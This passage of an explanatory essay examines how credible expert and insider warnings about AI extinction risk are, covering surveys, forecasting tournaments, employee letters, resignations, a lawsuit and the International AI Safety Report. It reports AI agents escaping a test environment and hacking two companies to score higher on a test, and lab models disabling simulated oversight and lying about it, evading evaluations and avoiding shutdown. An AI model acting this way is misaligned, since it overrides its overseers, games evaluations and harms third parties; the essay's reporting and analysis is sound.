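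The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median was twice as high among researchers asked about control. No individual contradicted himself, since each saw only one version of the question, but the survey assigned the versions at random, so the groups should be comparable. The word "control" probably brought a vivid possibility to mind. If a few words can double the median, nobody should treat 5 per cent as a measurement.

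The survey supports the extinction statement as a claim that the risk deserves more attention, but not as a claim that experts expect disaster. Of those who answered, 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. However, about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and more than half of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the extinction statement as evidence of "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. That is defensible if "significant" means worth working on, but misleading if readers take it to mean likely.

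*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field, found that many AI experts did not know basic terms from the safety literature. It also suggests why experts are split. The 111 respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that they expected to be able to switch off, and thought others overstated the risks. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Field had participants read one of four passages, three warnings and one ordinary news article, but none clearly changed their minds. The proportions are rough, because only about one in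 ten of the people he wrote to replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Results also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before the speakers began, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the organisers had also added a condition to the question.

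Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk does not regard these as independent judgements, because the models probably learned from much the same texts, including reports of the surveys. They are an almost pure case of Goldman's disciples. Someone who asks several chatbots about the danger will therefore find much more agreement than there is among the researchers.

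### Whether AI researchers can forecast extinction

The chance that AI will destroy humanity depends on how capable AI systems become, whether engineers can control them, how companies and governments react to early failures, and whether a hostile system could kill or overpower everyone. Skill in machine learning helps answer the first two questions. Answering the others takes political scientists, economists, soldiers and biologists, which makes the forecast a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense.

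Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that even the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends mostly on beliefs about history, such as whether technological trends tend to continue and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Hinton has similarly attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

Grace and colleagues warned that their participants were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The forecasts also varied with the format of the question. Half the participants gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The typical forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Participants also thought it would take about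 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The researchers had underestimated the speed of progress in their own field. Their estimates of extinction therefore rest on a mistaken timetable, though they were not necessarily too low, since faster progress might also produce better safety methods.

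Skilled forecasters are the obvious alternative to technical experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants wrote arguments, read each other's, and earned rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Even after this, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

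The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions that now have answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the eventual result an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

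Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants who predicted the next few years well were no more or less worried about the risks by 2100 than those who predicted them badly. Listeners therefore cannot yet use track records, the evidence Goldman favoured, to decide which group to believe about extinction.

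Someone who gave a 2.3 per cent chance to something that happened three years later should hesitate to put the risk over the rest of the century at less than half of one per cent, at least if that low figure rested on an expectation of slow progress. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds, and one of the most useful was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Members of the public who cannot settle the dispute can at least watch for the same event.

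There is good reason to believe machine-learning researchers when they say that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a system more capable than its makers. There is much less reason to believe them when they attach a probability to extinction, though no other group has yet shown that it can do better. A conditional warning would have suited their expertise, such as that people may lose control of their future if companies build systems that outperform people at everything before anyone can control such systems. This warning is longer than the 22-word extinction statement, and probably fewer chief executives would have signed it.

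### Advertising, regulation and distraction

Critics accused the executives of using the warnings as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI suited the marketing strategy of a man in Altman's position. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to a man in a brawl who shouts "hold me back!"

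The objection that the warning was advertising is strong against the executives. Altman might well have signed even if the danger was not real, so by Goldman's formula his signature is weak evidence of danger. The objection is much weaker against Bengio and the other academics, who made up most of the list and were not selling chatbots. Rushkoff granted that most of the signers meant well. Advertising also doesn't explain the pause letter, which asked companies to delay the product. But the Center put the company heads in the first sentence of its press release, and much of the coverage did the same. Their names brought attention but also let critics treat the academics' warning as a sales pitch.

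Critics also charged that the companies wanted rules that only large firms could afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, described some chief executives as "self-interested opportunists" who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and, the Los Angeles Times reported, wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had also asked for rules and then helped write them.

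Critics could point to financial interests among the people behind the warnings. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had announced a grant of about $5 million to the Center, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had led Anthropic's first large funding round. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the pause letter, so a pause might have helped him to catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Tallinn's signature is more credible because a pause would have hurt a company he partly owned.

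The statement contained no rules that could favour anyone, so the fairest test of the charge is what the signers did when rules were proposed. Altman had told the Senate that makers of the most powerful models should need a licence, but Time reported that he had also pushed back against the European Union's proposals. In 2024 the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio backed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it exempted small developers and the heads of the large firms had supposedly wanted such rules. Andreessen's firm also opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. This is strong evidence against the charge as applied to the Center and the academics, but rather weaker evidence against it as applied to Altman.

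The third objection came from researchers who study the harm AI already does. The pause letter's first footnote cites a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They responded in a statement that the harms were "real and present" and resulted from companies' actions, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. When the extinction statement came out, Dylan Baker of Gebru's institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted the public and regulators from concrete ones.

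Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and the Future of Life Institute said much the same. The survey by Grace and colleagues supports their reply as it applies to researchers. Asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86 per cent of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of widening economic inequality.

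Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract the public. It is much weaker evidence about regulators, who must divide limited time and budgets between risks, while a survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another.

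### What governments did

Officials reacted to the extinction statement within days. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. Guterres said the world must take the scientists' warnings seriously. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

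The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction or a pause. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Britain and the US announced institutes to do the testing. The governments asked Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

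The guest list gave some support to critics who feared distraction from present harms. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and others wrote to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. But the American government was also dealing with present harms. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud and workers' rights, and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

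The letter and the statement appeared while governments were already acting. The European Union had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and ChatGPT alone would have led Congress to hold hearings. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute nonetheless credited its letter with starting the global conversation. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". The statement has a stronger claim to influence because Guterres and von der Leyen cited its content and Sunak responded to it directly.

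Concern about AI crossed party lines in 2023. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in the Center's press release, 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI could threaten humanity's future, and Trump voters were somewhat more likely to think so than Biden voters. But the poll predates the statement, so it cannot show that the signers persuaded anyone.

Policy became more partisan than public opinion. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the US and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. Both institutes continued to test the companies' models.

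## Warnings from inside AI companies, 2023–2026

The chief executives who signed the extinction statement continued to develop new models. Over the next three years, some AI company employees also issued warnings, and several resigned to do so. Employees see models before release and hear what their managers say in private. But they also depend on the company for their pay, their shares and often their next job, so a listener needs to know what they lost by speaking.

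Geoffrey Hinton gave up fairly little to warn the public about AI. He left Google in May 2023 at 75, after ten years there, and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. When some readers took the interview as an attack on Google, he answered that the company had "acted very responsibly" and that he had left so that he could speak without considering how his remarks affected it. He did not claim to have seen anything alarming there. His warning relied on his expertise and his responsibility as one of the technology's makers. He would have had both if he had stayed, but resigning also gave him independence.

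Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led a team meant to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, quotes Leike's accusation that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not check this, and a sceptic could reply that he had simply lost an argument about resources. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later in the month he resigned.

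### Shares in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In May, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose vested shares, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

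Such terms also mislead people who don't know about them. If former employees will keep quiet whether or not a company is careless, the ratio in Goldman's formula is 1, and their silence is not evidence either way. Someone who noticed in 2023 that former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company might have taken this as a sign that little was wrong.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known of the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then released most former employees from the promise. That removed the threat to Kokotajlo's shares, so he gave up much less than he had expected. His choice is still good evidence of sincerity, because he made it when he thought he would lose the money.

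On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The group listed risks from inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and noted that the companies had acknowledged these risks. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

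The letter's signers argued that nobody outside the companies would hear about a danger in time unless employees could speak. Readers could judge this argument without trusting the signers on AI, because Vox had published the documents. That made the letter hard to attack, but the signers said almost nothing about what they had seen, so the public learned nothing new about the danger from it.

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes or breaches of regulation. In 2024 hardly any regulation covered the training of AI models, so an engineer who warned that a legal experiment was too dangerous had little protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, but it does not protect employees who tell the public.

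### Pacing the Frontier

By the summer of 2026 the companies were issuing warnings of their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code. On 21 July OpenAI announced that some of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

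A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

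The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that they did not want a pause. Many people who signed the 2023 pause letter did not want a pause either, but this time the text matched the signers' views.

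In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. Of its 1,134 entries, 867 gave a name and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. At least two of the seven named signers of the "Right to Warn" letter also signed, as did Leike.

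The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the total at 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 within a week. Mowshowitz also reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The proportion was much higher among the best-known researchers. The first day's list also included a recruiter, a content producer and several salespeople, whose signatures are some evidence of the mood in the companies but add almost nothing to the technical evidence.

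Nearly a quarter of the first signers were anonymous. Readers cannot check those signatures, and the anonymity is odd because the letter asked for so little and two of the biggest employers on the list supported it. Some signers may have feared for their careers, particularly at companies that had not endorsed the letter. Others may only have wanted to avoid online abuse.

Nate Soares thought the letter was much too mild. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent break-ins or the replacement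 of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get those signatories. Hendrycks had made the same compromise in his 22-word statement in 2023.

### When the employer approves

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On 29 July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reports.

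His remark weakens the signers' claim to independence. Readers pay attention to a letter from employees partly because the employer might object to it. If the employer helps with the wording and then praises the result, signing carries no risk and may please the boss, so a worried employee and an indifferent one are almost equally likely to sign. The request also suited the companies. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing their models under few clear rules. An international system that bound every competitor would probably have been easier for them to work under.

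But companies rarely announce that they cannot restrain themselves. The endorsements made it harder for either company to argue later that slowing down was unnecessary or that the market would handle the danger. The two companies were also bitter rivals, and each had reason to suspect that a slowdown would help the other. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that people should take such strong agreement across the industry seriously as a warning. Like the Soviet delegates to Pugwash, the signers were poor independent witnesses, but their employers' approval gave their words some official weight.

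Seventy of the first signers added personal comments, which are better evidence of what employees think because many of them went further than the signers' companies had. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which no company had asked for.

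The letter reached politicians. On 4 August Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cited "the serious warnings from the people building them" and called for mandatory rules (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). He also cited the break-ins, which people could believe had happened without trusting an employee's judgement. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

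### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was on the first day's list. On 8 September, six weeks after the letter appeared, he resigned and explained why on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who spoke soberly to the press expressed fear in private.

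Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same, and explains the difference mainly by timing, because opposition to data centres had hardened since the spring. He also describes the "availability cascade", a theory of the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not show whether Coxon was right.

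Coxon could show better than most that his warning had cost him money. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says that he left after four months and that Anthropic's shares vest after six. He told the reporter that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so his might have been worth a great deal. Kokotajlo had risked shares he already owned, while Coxon gave up shares he would have received if he had stayed another two months. He could have waited, collected them and then published the same post. His decision not to wait suggests that he thought the delay mattered, that he saw how much giving up the shares would help him, or both.

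Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still has an interest in the industry, though his proposals would hurt it. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that at a Stanford event in November he called for a limit of 5 per cent on the share of AI computing power used for training, and for an international agency to monitor chips and enforce the limit. He also said that the leading companies, which had endorsed the letter he signed, gave only "lip service to slowing down" so that their staff would not leave in large numbers.

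### Colleagues and critics

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied on X to confirm Coxon's account. "Jacob is correct", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. His own estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade was more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also judged current models low-risk.

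Hubinger's reply is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he still worked at Anthropic and was contradicting the impression that its safety work was under control. It would be strange for a company to advertise that it had no plan for controlling its product, even if it might use a warning about the product's power as advertising, as critics said of the 2023 statement. However, Hubinger did not explain how he arrived at the figure of 10 per cent.

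His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had claimed in 1955 that the men who knew most were the most gloomy, and Marks's claim has a similar weakness. Seniority at Anthropic is a poor measure of knowledge alone, because several of its founders left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety, so the most senior people were worried before they had seen any of the models in question. An anonymous staff survey could test Marks's claim, but could not have tested the manifesto's.

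Paul Christiano was more independent. He helped develop the method of training AI systems with human feedback, worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had worried about this for many years, but the new part of his warning was how soon he thought it could happen.

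Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warning as a "doom loop". That phrase does not address Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan. Politicians took up the warning within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

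Much of the criticism was about Coxon himself. Opponents mentioned his age and junior rank, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". His rank matters for claims about what Anthropic's leaders decide privately, since someone four months into a job may not know. It became much less relevant to his statement about what researchers believe after the head of alignment research confirmed it.

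Lorenz's more substantial complaint was that Coxon offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck, observed that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agreed with both. She gave Coxon credit for the lost shares but wanted documents, dates and a proposal. He later supplied proposals at Stanford. As for documents, his defenders can say that confidentiality agreements usually still bind departing employees. Forlini herself suggested that a vague warning might make it easier for others to speak.

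Coxon may also have had little to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was mostly judging the race, which anyone can do from public facts. His most useful report from inside was that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, which independent testers can check.

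### What a builder can testify to

In a post of 10 September, Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had signed the pause letter in 2023, accepted Coxon as a witness to what people in the laboratories believe, but not as an authority on whether AI will cause extinction. Coxon's famous sentence, taken literally, is about what the builders believe. He was a good witness to that, and colleagues promptly corroborated him. Most readers took the sentence as a forecast about the end of the world, which three years of training language models do not qualify anyone to make.

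The employees' belief is still some evidence for the forecast, because they are well informed and have strong financial reasons to be optimistic. How much evidence it provides depends on whether they reached the view independently. They work in the same few buildings, read the same essays and in many cases took the job because they already held the view, so the fears of hundreds of employees may be only slightly stronger evidence than those of a dozen.

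The science writer Philip Ball objects to this whole line of reasoning in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but notes that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon cited OpenAI's hacking incident, which had been in all the newspapers. He writes that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". He also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, because most of their predictions have been wrong.

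Ball is right about the number, but the record on predictions is more mixed than he allows. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet radiologists are still in demand. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament mostly expected too little progress.

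In October Ball went further, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complained that the press had assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best", and had hardly asked where the claims came from. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, arguing about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 already concedes too much, because the companies have persuaded everyone that the technology is so powerful that only they can understand and discuss it. Sanders gave these critics an example when he told the BBC that anyone who ignored the experts on this would be a "moron".

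Ball and Bender have good grounds to deny that building a system gives someone the right to decide what the public should fear or accept. Senator Kennedy made much the same point about the biologists at Asilomar. The objection is weaker against statements about the system itself. Builders know whether they have a method for making a model reliably obey them, and nobody is better placed to say that they don't. The warning also came from outside the industry. Bengio has spent his career in a university, and by September 2026 neither Hinton nor Christiano worked for any of the companies.

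The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, argues that the hacking incident was a security failure by OpenAI. In her account, engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet, and they could have stopped the model at any time if they had been paying attention. Coxon treated the incident as a sign of what more capable systems might do. The two readings are compatible, since a developer who is not paying attention has in practice lost control for as long as that lasts, but they lead to different remedies. Mitchell's reading supports ordinary security rules, which regulators could write and enforce now and which would be justified even if nobody believed AI could cause extinction.

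### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to resign. Resigning would let them speak independently and would deprive the companies of people whose presence reassures customers, regulators and new recruits. If Coxon is right that companies make concessions to prevent a mass exodus, the threat to leave is the employees' main source of influence, and it works only if some are prepared to carry it out. A single resignation removes one researcher, while the 546 people at Anthropic who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of 28 July made up almost a tenth of its staff.

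Some people who leave one AI company join another, although Bengio advised leaving all of them. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon had made the same move before he resigned. Someone who moves to a competitor with a better reputation can still call the first company careless, but has a new employer to protect.

Those who stay argue that they can do more from inside. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute that OpenAI's staff won, which former staff could not have done. Employees also see unreleased models, while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months at the present rate of progress. If the careful people resign, the company can replace them with people who care less. Coxon himself did not tell the Stanford students to stay away. Asked for career advice, he said that technically minded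 students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his fears about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he would help design the character of the company's models, though he believes that the kind of AI such companies are building could destroy humanity. He said that he spoke only for himself, and that he had shown the essay to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it. This honest disclosure let readers allow for the review, but the review also shows that people who stay at AI companies give up some independence, even when they write frankly.

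The argument for staying at an AI company is strongest for people who can stop something or who publish what they find, as Hubinger did when he said that Anthropic had no plan. It is much weaker for a safety researcher who warns only managers. Outsiders cannot distinguish that person's silence from contentment, just as they could not under OpenAI's old exit agreements.

### The warnings in court

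On 12 November 2026 several non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

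This use of the warnings avoids Marcus's objection because the plaintiffs do not need to show that Altman or Amodei can forecast extinction. It helps their case to show that the leaders believed their products might be catastrophic and kept building them, and courts generally allow a party's own words as evidence of what it believed. If the companies say the warnings were exaggerated, they confirm what critics have said since 2023, and few people would believe the next one, but standing by the warnings helps the plaintiffs. They will probably argue instead that a court is the wrong place to set national policy on AI, which would let them avoid saying whether they stand by the warnings.

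The suit may also make company warnings less common. Until November, an executive who spoke of extinction risked little more than mockery. Company lawyers now have a reason to advise against such statements and to look more closely at what employees post.

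## AI assessment panels and broad coalitions, 2025–2026

The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk drew attention because famous people had signed it, so its critics wrote about the signers. Since then, scientists and campaigners have tried to support warnings about AI in other ways. Some have set up expert panels with published rules, as climate scientists did. Others have recruited signers who disagree about nearly everything else, so that nobody can dismiss them as a faction.

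### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and decides the final wording. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. A nominee who objects to the near-final text can ask the team to record the objection in a footnote or an appendix.

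Governments can therefore comment on the report but cannot block a sentence, unlike with IPCC summaries, which they approve line by line. This protects the writers from government vetoes, but it also means governments are less committed to the conclusions. Saudi delegates committed their government to a conclusion it disliked when they accepted the IPCC's word "unequivocal", while a Saudi nominee can comment on Bengio's draft without committing Saudi Arabia to anything in it.

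The 2026 edition has more than 30 writers, including Sayash Kapoor, and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Both are computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed drafts. China, India and Saudi Arabia are listed as having nominated panellists, but the US is not. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or any government. Since nobody involved has to agree with all of it, its authority comes almost entirely from how it was produced.

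Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They argue that this would happen only if the systems were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and were deployed in a way that gave them the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computers or a power grid.

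Most of their evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false answers about it. Models also regularly recognize when they are being tested, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. However, AI agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto. The writers concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that nobody could yet tell whether later ones would.

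The International AI Safety Report describes experts' disagreement about the risk of losing control of AI without trying to agree on a probability. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. This is more informative than a list of signatures, because readers can see which evidence would change the experts' minds. But it gives a minister little help in deciding how worried to be, since its overall finding is that expert opinion "varies greatly".

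The report is also slow. The 2026 edition, released in February, covers evidence published before December 2025. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents came to light that July, but readers of the report would have expected such behaviour only in staged experiments. Bengio's team issues shorter updates between editions, including two in autumn 2025, but a panel that waits for reviewers will usually lag behind events.

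The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first discussed. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after consultation, they chose to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, where the evidence is most uncertain, and to leave the broader effects to others. Researchers who study present harms can repeat their 2023 objection that a focus on extreme risks draws attention away from real ones. The drafting rules do not address this objection, because the chair chooses the scope before anyone starts writing.

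### The UN's scientific panel

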